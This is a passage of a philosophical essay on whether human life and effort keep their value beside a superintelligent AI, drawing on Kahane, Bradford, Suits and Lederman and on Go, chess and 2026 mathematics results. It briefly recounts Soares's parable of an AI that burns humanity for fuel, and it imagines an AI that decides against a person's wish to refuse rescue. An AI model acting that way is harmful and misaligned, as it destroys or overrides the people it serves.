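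Soares illustrates the second worry with a parable. An AI burns all humans for fuel, captures the stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy an odd drive left over from its training. The shows are extremely complex, and no two puppets say the same thing. But there is no audience, because the AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart. Anyone who admires intelligence or complexity for its own sake would apparently have to call this a success.

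Stewart suspects that the successor view attracts people partly because it would be a relief. Humanity has run the world badly, and handing the job to something cleverer would excuse everyone from trying to do better. That may explain why some people hold the view, but it is not a reason to reject it.

Human beings may well not be the last or the best form of intelligent life, and it does seem arrogant to insist that they must be, but it does not follow that their deaths would be no great loss. Each generation of parents expects its children to take over, and many parents hope that their children will be better than they are, but nobody infers that the children may kill them. The inference works only if people are mere containers for intelligence or happiness, so that a larger container can replace a smaller one without loss. If a person's interests count for her own sake, the existence of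 something better does not compensate her for being killed.

In the example future, AI does not replace people. The successor view is relevant only because it suggests that the AI is what really matters there and that the people are just left over from an earlier stage. For that to be true, the AI would at least need a life that mattered for its own sake, and being fast and capable does not guarantee that it has one.

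### A shrinking share of value

Someone could accept all of this and still feel that human life would matter less beside a superintelligence. Kahane's *Our Cosmic Insignificance* offers the best account of what this feeling might be about. The paper is mainly about the size of the universe, which makes many people feel that nothing they do is important. Kahane thinks size is irrelevant to our importance, because empty space and burning gas don't compete with human beings for concern, but other minds would.

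Shakespeare's plays made Ben Jonson less important, and the argument applies the same measure of importance to everything that ever exists. If life on Earth has value and nothing elsewhere does, then life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe and is as important as anything could be. If human lives also have much more value than those of other animals, humanity has most of that importance. But if the universe contains many other intelligent beings, humanity is much less important, and even less so if its greatest achievements look feeble beside theirs. Since nobody knows whether such beings exist, Kahane concludes that people may or may not be immensely significant.

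A superintelligence on Earth could dilute human importance even if there are no aliens. Suppose all human life has a value of 100 units and nothing else has any value.

| Value of human life | Value of AI minds | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |

The human share falls by a factor of a thousand, but the value of human life stays at 100 in every row. Friendships are still as good, and toothaches as bad, as they were in the first row.

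Kahane adds that the remains of an ancient statue are worth more if few others like it survive, and that intelligent life might similarly have some extra value because it is rare. If so, superior minds would slightly reduce the value of human life as well as its share of the total value. But another statue makes the first less rare only if it is of the same kind, and machines that had never been children or grown old would not make human lives more common.

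There are good reasons to doubt that people care about their share. If a plague killed everyone but one man, his share of the value of humanity would rise to 100%, but he would have no reason to be pleased. Between 1974 and 2022, the world's population grew from about four billion to about eight billion. This roughly halved the share of each person alive, yet few people can have felt any less significant as a result. Kahane points out that individuals are already insignificant in this sense because there are so many others. In the last row of the table, a person's share would fall from one part in eight billion to one part in eight trillion, but it is hard to believe that this is what anyone dreads about AI.

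Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, offers a different explanation of why people feel insignificant. Writers who complain of human insignificance describe how small and brief human life is, but Hughes has not found one who mentions the possibility of other intelligent beings. Imagining a universe without any does not make Hughes feel more important, and if anything makes things worse. Hughes thinks people really miss causal power, since they cannot move the stars and the universe will carry on without them. Hughes also thinks this lack of power need not trouble anyone much, because power is valuable only as a means, and most of what people care about is on Earth.

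This diagnosis fits the fear of AI better than Kahane's does, but the consolation fits less well. People who learn that they cannot steer a distant galaxy lose no power they ever had. In the example future, they would lose power over local matters, such as which hospitals their towns build. If that loss is what troubles them, their complaint is about control, and it would be the same if the AI felt nothing and had no value.

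Kahane holds that what is important merits attention, so the worry about shares may also come from a fear that nobody will attend to humans once there is something more interesting. Human attention is limited, so a single patient's pain can go unnoticed in a crowded ward, but a superintelligence would be much less limited. Kahane makes a similar point about the cosmic standpoint, which takes in everything and is not a view from far away. A witness who saw all of space and time would know about each toothache on Earth. The AI in the example future has a reason to care about the toothache and plenty of time to do so.

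### Significant from whose point of view?

Some philosophers think the worry about cosmic significance makes no sense. Bernard Williams held that there is "no other point of view except ours" from which human activities could have or lack significance. He thought the idea of a cosmic test that people might fail was left over from a time when they believed in God. Hughes reports that Simon Blackburn answers the question of whether human life has meaning or significance by asking, "To whom?"

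Kahane replies that Williams confuses where value comes from with how widely it applies. Even if all value comes from human attitudes, people can still use their own standards to compare everything in the universe, just as someone who thinks that mathematics is a human invention can still calculate the universe's age. People might compare unfavorably, because by ordinary human standards, a being that suffers more than they do, or loves more deeply, would matter a great deal.

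That seems right, but it helps Williams's opponents less than it appears to, because it shows only that people can rank themselves against everything else, not that they should feel diminished if they come second.

A superintelligence would make Williams's remark false in a more literal way, because there would be another point of view. Blackburn's question would have two answers, since human life could matter to people and to machines. Nobody knows how machines would regard human life. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists some principles a sentient superintelligence might follow. Such a machine might put its own needs above those of less sentient species, as people do. It might also protect people because they have kinds of experience it cannot reproduce, or treat them well in the hope that its own successors will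 treat it well. Van Belle says that no empirical evidence supports the list.

A machine's low opinion of people would affect their standing, not their worth. A slave did not count for less because his owner thought so. A superintelligence would be harder to dismiss than a slave owner, since it would be right about so many other things. But for it to be right about this, some fact about people would have to make them matter less, and being slower and less able does not seem to be such a fact.

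### Angels and earlier humiliations

People have believed in superior minds before. Medieval Christians placed nine orders of angels between themselves and God. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* notes that Thomas Aquinas attributed dignity and personhood to angels and to God, and that the tendency to reserve dignity for human beings dates only from Kant. Aquinas therefore considered human beings persons even though he thought angels were greater ones.

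By Kahane's measure, medieval Christians had almost no cosmic significance. If a perfect God exists, human value is negligible beside his, and Kahane adds that people would also be far less significant than Satan. Yet medieval Christians did not generally conclude that human life was unimportant. They thought that God had become a man, and that each person had an immortal soul whose fate was of the greatest importance. This is fairly good evidence that people can have a tiny share of the total value without feeling insignificant. Hughes's theory accounts for this case a little better, since believers might feel that they share in God's power through their allegiance and prayers.

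The example of the angels is less reassuring about AI than it looks. Human life was important in the medieval Christian story because humans played a central part in it and the highest being of all loved them, not because the angels were superior. The AI in the example future cares about human happiness, which is something like that love, but it doesn't give humans a central part.

In 1917, Sigmund Freud wrote that human self-regard had suffered three great blows. Copernicus had removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that people are animals, and Freud believed his own work had shown that people are not masters of their own minds. More recent writers have proposed that machines surpassing human intelligence will be a fourth.

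Perhaps the first blow should not have hurt. Kahane remarks that tradition put hell at the centre of the Earth, and that Dante put Satan in the middle of it. Galileo even presented the change as good news, since the Earth was no longer the place where the universe's refuse collected. People also recovered from all three blows, which may suggest they would recover from another.

But Freud's three blows changed what people believed about themselves without changing their situation. They had always lived on a moving planet and had always been animals, and learning this didn't take away anyone's job or vote. The fourth blow would change their situation. It would also damage the usual consolation for the other three, that human beings had been clever enough to discover such things. Blaise Pascal called man "a thinking reed", the feeblest thing in nature but nobler than a universe that could crush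 him, because the universe wouldn't know it was doing so. An AI would know, so Pascal's reasoning wouldn't make man nobler than the AI.

Pascal's comparison would fail, but people would still think as well as they ever had. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey made a similar point that relies less on rank. Kahane quotes him as saying that he did not feel humble before the stars, because they cannot "think or love", and that he took no credit for weighing nearly seventeen stone. Someone who values thought and love for their own sake does not need to be the only one capable of them, or the best at them.

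Unlike the archangels medieval farmers believed in, a superintelligence would be present in people's daily lives and could take their jobs. But if greater minds did lower people's moral status, it is hard to see why it would matter where those minds lived. Distance also makes no difference to humanity's share of the total value in the universe, so brilliant aliens in another galaxy would reduce that share as much as an equally valuable AI on Earth. Such aliens may already exist, in which case people have lived with the loss throughout history without noticing it.

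Distance does matter to claims on resources. A super-beneficiary in another galaxy has no use for anyone's farmland, but one running in the local data centre needs electricity that might have heated a house. Distance probably also affects how people feel. Someone who easily admires a great pianist on a recording may find it harder to practise scales when the pianist lives upstairs. Experiments on threatened self-worth may help show how much such comparisons hurt, but living near someone more capable does not make a person count for less.

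## Does human effort still matter when machines do everything better?

Even if people matter as much as ever, they may have nothing to do that seems worth the effort. In the example future, a machine could have done anything a person does, and done it sooner and better. The heads of two leading AI companies doubt that this will leave people without purpose. Lederman quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting. He also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who says future jobs may look as "fake" to us as ours would to a subsistence farmer. Altman has no doubt that those jobs will feel very important to the people doing them.

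These comparisons are less reassuring than they look because people who gave up hunting took up work that others needed, such as farming and later medicine and plumbing. In the example future, nobody needs anyone's work. Altman also predicts only how the jobs will feel, and a job can feel important when it isn't, as it might to a man guarding an empty warehouse that he believes is full.

### Being first and being needed

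Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the best things a person could do with their life. His heroes included the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott. Amundsen reached the South Pole with skis and dogs in December 1911. Scott abandoned the motor sledges he had hoped to use, and his party hauled their own loads the rest of the way. They arrived a month after Amundsen and found his flag. Scott called the Pole an awful place to have reached "without the reward of priority", and he died on the way back.

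Something can be discovered for the first time only once, so discoveries are in limited supply. If machines made all the remaining ones, no human could live as a discoverer. Lederman finds this argument appealing but has come to think that being first is not what matters. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy, understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

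The example shows that priority was a small part of what made Fleming's work valuable. But the alien never gave anyone on Earth penicillin, so people still needed Fleming, whereas the future AI would hand out the drug. A second Fleming wouldn't be first, and patients wouldn't need him. If discoveries matter for their results, his would have lost most of its value. He would still enjoy working it out and would understand it. Lederman suggests later in the essay that understanding some things, such as mathematics or the nature of our existence, is good in itself, even for people who get there second. For example, a student who finally understands a proof from 1750 gains something, although thousands of people understood it before her.

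The loss of the patients is more serious. Lederman uses "service" to mean work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and thinks it makes the worker's life go better. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the modern use of the word "robot", the manager of a robot factory promises to free everybody from poverty and "the degradation of labor". His engineer replies that there was "something good in service". Karl Marx went further in his 1844 notebooks, arguing that people fully realise their human nature by producing what others need.

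Lederman agrees that the end of needed work would be a real loss, but denies that it would make human life worse overall. He points out that most work is bad. In 2021, for example, Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a hugely popular post called "Lying Flat is Justice". Luo couldn't find a job that left him time for himself, so he cycled to Tibet and back instead. Lederman also thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of other people's diseases because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. He expects much more important goods to make up for the loss, including love of family and friends, new kinds of art, and perhaps a view from Olympus Mons on Mars.

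Luo objected to a job that took all his time, not to being useful, so his story proves less than it seems to. The charge of narcissism is fair against anyone who wants the diseases back, but a retired firefighter can be glad that there are fewer fires and still miss being the person people called. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the other goods outweigh that loss, and people disagree. One reader who commented on the essay had been retired for four years, did not look for meaning in life, and was happy with films, books and video games. Another felt that without any prospect of work, one might as well die. Even the happy retiree is an imperfect guide to the example future, because he probably has a career to look back on, which people born into that future would not have.

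### Grief for something nobody would bring back

Lederman compares the end of needed work to the loss of the dialects of Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Chestnuts were once such a staple there that one village calls a street lined with chestnut trees "bread street". The dialects have one word for boiled chestnuts and others for dried ones. Behind the village of Sellero, every hundred yards of the walk to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up, too fast to name the places they pass, and no longer speak the dialect. The old people feel the loss, but even they do not want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal.

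Lederman thinks it would be reasonable to grieve for needed work in the same way without wanting it back. He expects the grief to fall hardest on people like himself, who have built their identities around their professions, but thinks the next generation will manage well. He ends the essay still afraid, because he might not know how to be proud of a life of family, art and games, even if it were far better than his own.

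This argument is convincing about grief, which people can feel for a change they rightly welcome. The next generation's contentment is less convincing as evidence that all is well. Children who never learned the dialect wouldn't miss it even if it had been the best thing in the valley. To know whether they had lost anything important, we would need to know what effort was worth.

### What makes something an achievement

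The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory from her book *Achievement*. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in some product. The product itself may be worthless. Merely being on top of Mount Everest, for example, has no value. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. The competence requirement excludes someone who reaches a goal by accident while hopelessly confused about how to get there, but it allows some luck, which played a large part in the development of penicillin.

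Bradford argues that difficulty can make an activity more valuable, even though people usually try to avoid it, because a good life consists partly in exercising characteristically human capacities. Difficult activities exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks exercising the two together is worth more than exercising them separately. Someone who spent the morning on a strenuous but mindless task and the afternoon on a clever but effortless one would therefore miss part of the value.

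Most of this would survive in the example future. Bradford observes that going up Everest by helicopter is not much of an achievement, while climbing it is. The existence of helicopters does not make the climb easier, so a climber who could have flown achieves as much as one who could not. Similarly, a machine that can prove a theorem in a second does not make the theorem easier for a person who refuses its help. Achievements would lose only the extra value that comes from producing something valuable. A woman who worked out a cure for cancer after the AI had already distributed one would have done something very difficult without curing anyone.

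In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan makes a similar point by asking whether fighter jets undermine the achievement of the world's fastest sprinter. Karlan also doubts that being the best is worth much in itself. If there were only five Go players in the universe and none of them had any talent, one of them would still be the greatest. A great player's career is valuable mostly because of the games. A theory like Bradford's also doesn't require that only humans have the relevant capacities, so it would not matter if aliens or machines had them too.

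Bradford may have put too much weight on difficulty. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with no effort of will. It would be strange to say that she had achieved nothing. In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), the philosopher Sukaina Hirji proposes that an achievement can express any of a range of human capacities, not only the will. Karlan retells Hirji's story of a gifted brother and sister in Elizabethan England. The brother gets every chance to develop and becomes a famous poet. The sister writes worse poems in the time her household duties leave her. If difficulty mattered most, her struggle might make up for the weaker poems, yet it seems obvious that her society wronged her by holding her back. Hirji's account makes the example future look better, because machines could do the sister's housework and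 give her excellent teachers.

Bradford asks why people shouldn't start washing all their clothes on a washboard, since this would be difficult and therefore an achievement. Part of her answer is that people have more valuable achievements to pursue. Her answer implies that the case for the washboard would be slightly stronger if machines took over some of those achievements, though it would still be weaker than the case for learning the cello.

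### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, are more worried. They assess an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort, time or stress it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation at work tends to reduce all of these except voluntariness. An "achievement gap" opens when machines produce the valuable results and people can no longer take much credit for them.

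The gap can affect people who keep their jobs. Workers who maintain machines are like a musician's road crew, who help make the concert possible but don't play in it. An Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may work very hard but decide almost nothing. Even the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, cannot take credit for its individual moves, because it learned its own strategies. In the example future, the gap at work is complete because nobody's job needs doing.

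Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people might find other achievements in hobbies, sport, art and family projects, which they could choose more freely than most people now choose jobs. But they warn that machines may create achievement gaps there too. They also hold that nobody can earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. For example, a surgeon who operated with one hand tied behind her back would deserve a reprimand. This seems to be a problem for the example future, where people could avoid almost any difficulty by asking the AI for help.

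Whether a difficulty is arbitrary depends on what the person is trying to do. A surgeon is trying to make a patient well, and tying up her hand gets in the way of that. A high jumper is trying to clear a bar by jumping, so a ladder would not help. Danaher and Nyholm seem to accept something like this, because they think Lee Sedol's eighteen world titles deserve praise even though his winning them was objectively neither good nor bad.

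Karlan thinks the real danger is that people will stop doing difficult things. Predicting how proteins fold used to take great skill, and universities paid biologists to acquire it because it was useful. Now that the program AlphaFold makes accurate predictions, people could still learn the skill for its own sake, but Karlan doubts that anyone will pay them to. Karlan adds that talent usually needs expensive training, so in an unequal society the opportunities may go to those who are already rich. These problems are serious for the next few decades but smaller in the example future, where people are well off and the AI, which aims to make them happy, could find a teacher for anyone who asked.

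### Unnecessary obstacles

Bernard Suits had people like the high jumper in mind in his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, a player tries to achieve some state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means, and the player accepts these limits just because they make the activity possible. For example, a marathon runner who took a taxi would reach the finish line sooner but would not have run the marathon.

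Suits defends a life without work. He argues that prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as survival, and that they want to make as few of these sacrifices as possible. So the ideal of work, like the ideal of preventive medicine, is to make itself unnecessary. Suits imagines that machines have achieved this and can supply anything anybody wants. He thinks people would then have nothing left to do but play games, and that this would be the ideal of existence.

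The idea covers much more than chess. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), John Danaher distinguishes games by design, which people invent as games, from games by default. If machines would build anyone a house, building one yourself would be a game by default, and so would hunting or scientific research. Lederman prefers to call these "artificial projects", and notes that people already get a lot from them when they learn a piano piece or train for a marathon. In *Automation and Utopia*, which Lederman discusses, Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten the day when nobody has to do it.

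Christopher Yorke objects that we have no idea what games could keep people interested forever. Philosophical Disquisitions reports his argument that a game grows dull once everybody knows how to win it, and that players with endless time might exhaust even games of great skill. Danaher replies that people could keep inventing new games, and that a machine's solution to a game may be one that no human could follow. His reply seems good enough for people with ordinary lifespans, since few of them ever run out of music to learn.

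Lederman thinks people would also have one purpose that isn't artificial, which is to form their own characters. A person partly shapes her own patience, humour and tastes, and no machine could do that for her.

### Raising a child

Human effort is easier to defend in hobbies than in raising children, because someone who plays the cello badly does little harm to anyone else. In *Deep Utopia*, as Lederman reports, Bostrom suggests that parents who love their children might eventually give up raising them. A machine could teach a child to read better than they could, and it would never lose patience. If a father would sometimes snap at his daughter and the machine would not, it would be selfish of him to insist on raising her himself.

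Suits's theory is little help to the father, because turning down the machine imposes an obstacle on his daughter as well as on himself. A climber who turns down the helicopter takes on the obstacle only for herself. Bradford counts raising a family as an achievement, but that hardly justifies giving the girl a worse childhood so that her father can achieve something.

Lederman finds the question hard. He replies that much of the work of care concerns small needs, and that the value people get from helping each other may outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better. That seems right for small failures such as a burnt supper. But a commenter on the essay asks whether you should hand over your children if the greatest parent in human history moved in next door. Hardly anyone would say yes. One reason is that a child wants her own father at the school play, and the neighbour cannot take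 his place by being more attentive.

A machine could do many of the tasks of parenthood better than a parent, but not all of them. It should probably set a child's broken arm, and a father who insisted on doing it himself would deserve Bostrom's criticism. But some of what people want from each other has to come from a particular person, such as a husband's remorse, which a machine couldn't feel on his behalf even if it could write a better apology than most husbands.

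Children become attached to whoever looks after them. A girl whom a machine had fed, taught and comforted since birth might want the machine at her school play rather than the father who left all her care to it. This gives parents a reason to do some of the feeding and bathing themselves, even if they do it a little worse. Some human effort can therefore still be needed even when every material need is met, as long as people go on wanting things from one another.

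### Does anything depend on it?

Many people feel that a life of chosen obstacles would be empty because nothing would be at stake. Philosophical Disquisitions concedes that games in Suits's utopia are inconsequential, since winning them earns no money and opens no opportunities. Jason Polak, another commenter on Lederman's essay, thinks most people need objectives beyond games to find real meaning. The objection also appears in Suits's own book, where, as Research Outreach explains, the Grasshopper's view of life clashes with that of the ants, who believe in work.

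Suits's Grasshopper replies that carpenters, politicians and saints are all playing games already without realising it. This is hard to believe of carpenters, because their roofs keep out the rain whether or not they are playing a game. Lederman gives Polak a more modest answer. Lederman says he is not a particularly good rock climber and will never write a novel, but climbing and reading novels are part of who he is. He suspects that academics like himself are worse than most people at finding meaning outside their jobs. He may well be right, but his answer shows only that games can matter to the people who play them, and Polak wanted something to depend on the result.

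Kolers (2015), in *The Grasshopper’s Error*, defends the view that the best life is one played as an open-ended game with other games nested inside it. This suggests a better reply. The outcome of any one match or concert may matter very little, but a person has only one life, and someone who lives it badly cannot start again. That would be as true in the example future as it is now.

People might also create new stakes. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that wants easily turn into needs, and that people who no longer had to worry about food might pursue status just as urgently. Winning would then matter, but a world in which everyone competed desperately for rank could be worse than one with dull jobs.

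It is also unclear whether high stakes are desirable. A surgeon's work has high stakes because the patient may die, and patients would happily do without that risk. But explorers sometimes choose to risk their own lives. Scott's journey would have been a different kind of undertaking if a rescue craft had followed him all the way. In the example future, one probably would follow him, because the AI values human happiness and would therefore try to keep him alive. Scott could ask for the craft to stay away, but the AI would make the final decision.

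In the example future, human effort would still have much of its meaning, though it would lose most of its effect. People could still do difficult things well, understand the world and be needed by those who love them. But they could not cure a disease or feed a stranger who would otherwise go hungry. That is a grave loss for anyone who thinks a good life must include doing some good beyond one's own circle. Lederman is probably right that the loss would be worth bearing for most people, if only because so much work today is unpleasant and so many needs are terrible.

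Whether people can still struggle with a problem would depend largely on whether AI withholds the answer. One reader of Lederman's essay imagines an AI that knows the answers to open mathematical questions and refuses to reveal them until a human has worked them out. Mathematicians could then be the first people to find a result, even though the AI already knew it.

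## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics when machines pulled ahead

The example future has no precedent, but machines have already overtaken some people at their life's work. Chess players lost their lead in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and Go players lost theirs in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Research mathematicians are losing theirs now. In 2026, AI systems settled a series of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. These players and mathematicians know something about being outclassed by machines, though none of them has yet been ruled by one.

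### Why Lee Sedol stopped playing

Lee retired from professional Go in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that he was retiring because, even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He thought his single win against AlphaGo was probably due to a bug.

This complaint is about rank, which alone doesn't seem enough to explain giving up, since nearly every professional plays for years without being the best in the world. Lee gave a fuller explanation in an August 2026 interview, Yeon Ji-an's *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*. He had always assumed he would inspire people by advancing the technique of Go or showing other players where the game should go next. Once players had to study and follow AI, he saw no path left to show anyone, and being a Go player lost its meaning for him. He had also learned Go as an art, which he thinks should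 have no right answers, but he found himself studying from what was in effect an answer sheet.

So Lee lost the effect he had hoped to have on the game, and much of the meaning with it, but he kept his social standing. He is now a professor at a Korean science university. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes a five-part television series called "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which he washes the windows of tall buildings and delivers yogurt drinks. He told Yeon, laughing, that he was the first person to lose his job to AI, and that he is still looking for a new main occupation. But he would play AlphaGo again, and he considers it a great honour to have been the first to face it.

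### Players who carried on

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that professional Go players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. They examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move, they had a superhuman program compare the player's chances of winning after it with the chances after moves the AI would have chosen, which meant generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. After superhuman programs appeared, players also tried more moves that had never been recorded before, and such moves became associated with better decisions.

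The data are now five years old, and a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the programs caused the change. The method also counts a move as good if a program rates it highly, so a player who had memorised the program's openings would score well without understanding them.

Later work suggests that the burst of novelty did not last. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that professionals abandoned the standard openings earlier and more often after 2016, but that the disruption looks modest and brief compared with four centuries of recorded games. Variety in openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before the programs arrived, as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the other parts, in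 professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AI arrived, this dependence has increased in professional play, as it does in the programs' own games. Professionals seem to have learned something real about Go, partly by playing more like the programs.

In Jang Min-kwon's *AI's Advance After AlphaGo* (2026), Lee Sedol described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's top player, as the difference between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown that people improve quickly when they study AI. But in Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026), he adds that the programs have widened the gap between strong and weaker players, because the strongest make better use of them. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped that learning from the same programs would make people more equal.

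In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo, a leading Go program, and won two of them. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* rightly called this an encouraging sign of human capabilities, but the terms were far from equal. Yangcheng Evening News's *Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by four and a half points. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top Player Beat AI* (2026) reports that he won the third by eleven and a half. Shin's achievement was still remarkable, because KataGo had beaten other professionals decisively at the same handicap.

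Rules about pace like these could help people negotiate with faster machines. Here they produced a real contest, but they did not make the two sides equal in judgement. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has already found the answer. Strong humans therefore avoid fights and try to protect their head start. Even the best player in the world assumes that KataGo is right, although it has no authority over anyone.

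Machines pulled ahead in chess earlier than in Go, but there is less evidence about what followed. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Math after AI*, says that chess is "actually thriving" nearly thirty years after Deep Blue, but he gives no figures. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed chess experts and found that 60% thought heavy reliance on AI had reduced the differences between players' styles. Their complaint resembles what the measurements show in Go, though some of the experts may be nostalgic.

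Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, finds "small comfort" in the frequent reassurance that mathematicians will survive because chess did. Nobody makes children study chess from kindergarten to the end of high school, and it is hard to earn a living as a chess tutor. A game can survive because people never expected it to be useful, but universities employ mathematicians largely because engineers and businesses need what they teach.

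### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics changed so fast that careful forecasts went out of date within weeks. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach for an AI working entirely alone. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The table gives the year's main results as listed in Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026).

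| Date in 2026 | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in geometry | An OpenAI model disproved it |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture, in algebra | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic disproved it with Claude |
| 8 September | Whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down | OpenAI proved that they can |
| October | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how hard some problems are for computers | OpenAI disproved it |
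| November | Whether the fluid equations can break down with no outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that they can |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers | Alpöge proved it with Claude |
| 24 November | The exponent that measures how hard it is to multiply matrices | OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4 |

Pagel also used Wikipedia's list to count the famous problems that mathematicians have solved each year since 2015. They solved about three a year until 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

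The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that depended on it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) reports that Alpöge released a proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it by the next day. According to Pagel, nobody has read all of it, and Alpöge estimates that a version people could read would exceed 250,000 pages. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

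The systems did more than calculate by brute force. Pagel compares them to a research team that proposes a strategy, breaks the problem into smaller claims and abandons dead ends, while a human frames the question and steers. The human steering may already be the weaker part of the collaboration. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### What mathematicians are mourning

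Some of the grief is for particular problems. Hannah Fry, who wrote her PhD on the Navier–Stokes equations, told the mathematics magazine Plus that while everyone else argued about the proof and the prize, she was taking a moment "to mourn the equations". Yates compares the end of the Riemann hypothesis to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone, and that other landmarks may soon follow. A human proof would also have ended the problem, and mathematicians have been looking for one for a century and a half, so this part of the grief can't be only about machines.

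Other losses are more specific to AI. Barak's favourite activity used to be staring at a blank sheet of paper and trying to grasp something abstract with nothing but his mind. He shares the excitement and grief he sees among his colleagues. The mathematician Terence Tao, in an interview that McBurnett quotes, said there was "something romantic" about the heroic age of mathematics, when Andrew Wiles could work alone in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Tao thinks the subject is moving into an industrial era that will make exciting things possible but lose some things too.

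Avigad describes a project that shows how the loss can feel to someone starting a career. In 2024, a student named Sidharth Hariharan began working with Maryna Viazovska to translate her celebrated proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean. Volunteers joined, and the team welcomed help from AI companies. One of them, Math Inc., contributed openly in November 2025 and then went quiet. Early in 2026, Hariharan came to Avigad's office looking pale. He had learned that the company's AI had finished the translation in secret.

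Nobody had doubted that Viazovska's theorem was true. The team wanted to understand it better and to build a library that others could use, so the main value of the task the company took over lay in doing it well. The company and the team later agreed to share the credit and improve the code together. People can keep doing something on their own after a machine does it faster, but Hariharan's case suggests that it is harder to continue a shared project after somebody has announced that it is complete.

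### Answers and understanding

Many mathematicians have responded by arguing that proving theorems was never the point. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, develops this view in the most detail. Mathematicians want several things, such as solved problems, new theories, trained students and beautiful work. In the past these usually came together, because anyone who solved a hard problem tended to develop a new technique, teach it to students and write it up, so solving problems was a good proxy for the rest. Tao expects AI to break this connection, since a machine can produce the solution without the other things.

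Tao thinks a result should go through five stages: someone finds a proof, someone checks it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it enters the textbooks in its best form, which is seldom its first. AI has made proofs plentiful, so he wants mathematicians to get less prestige for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. He suggests that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

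Tao also sees value in the awkwardness of human writing. An author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows the reader which parts are difficult. A polished AI proof may be harder to learn from, even if it is easier to read. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

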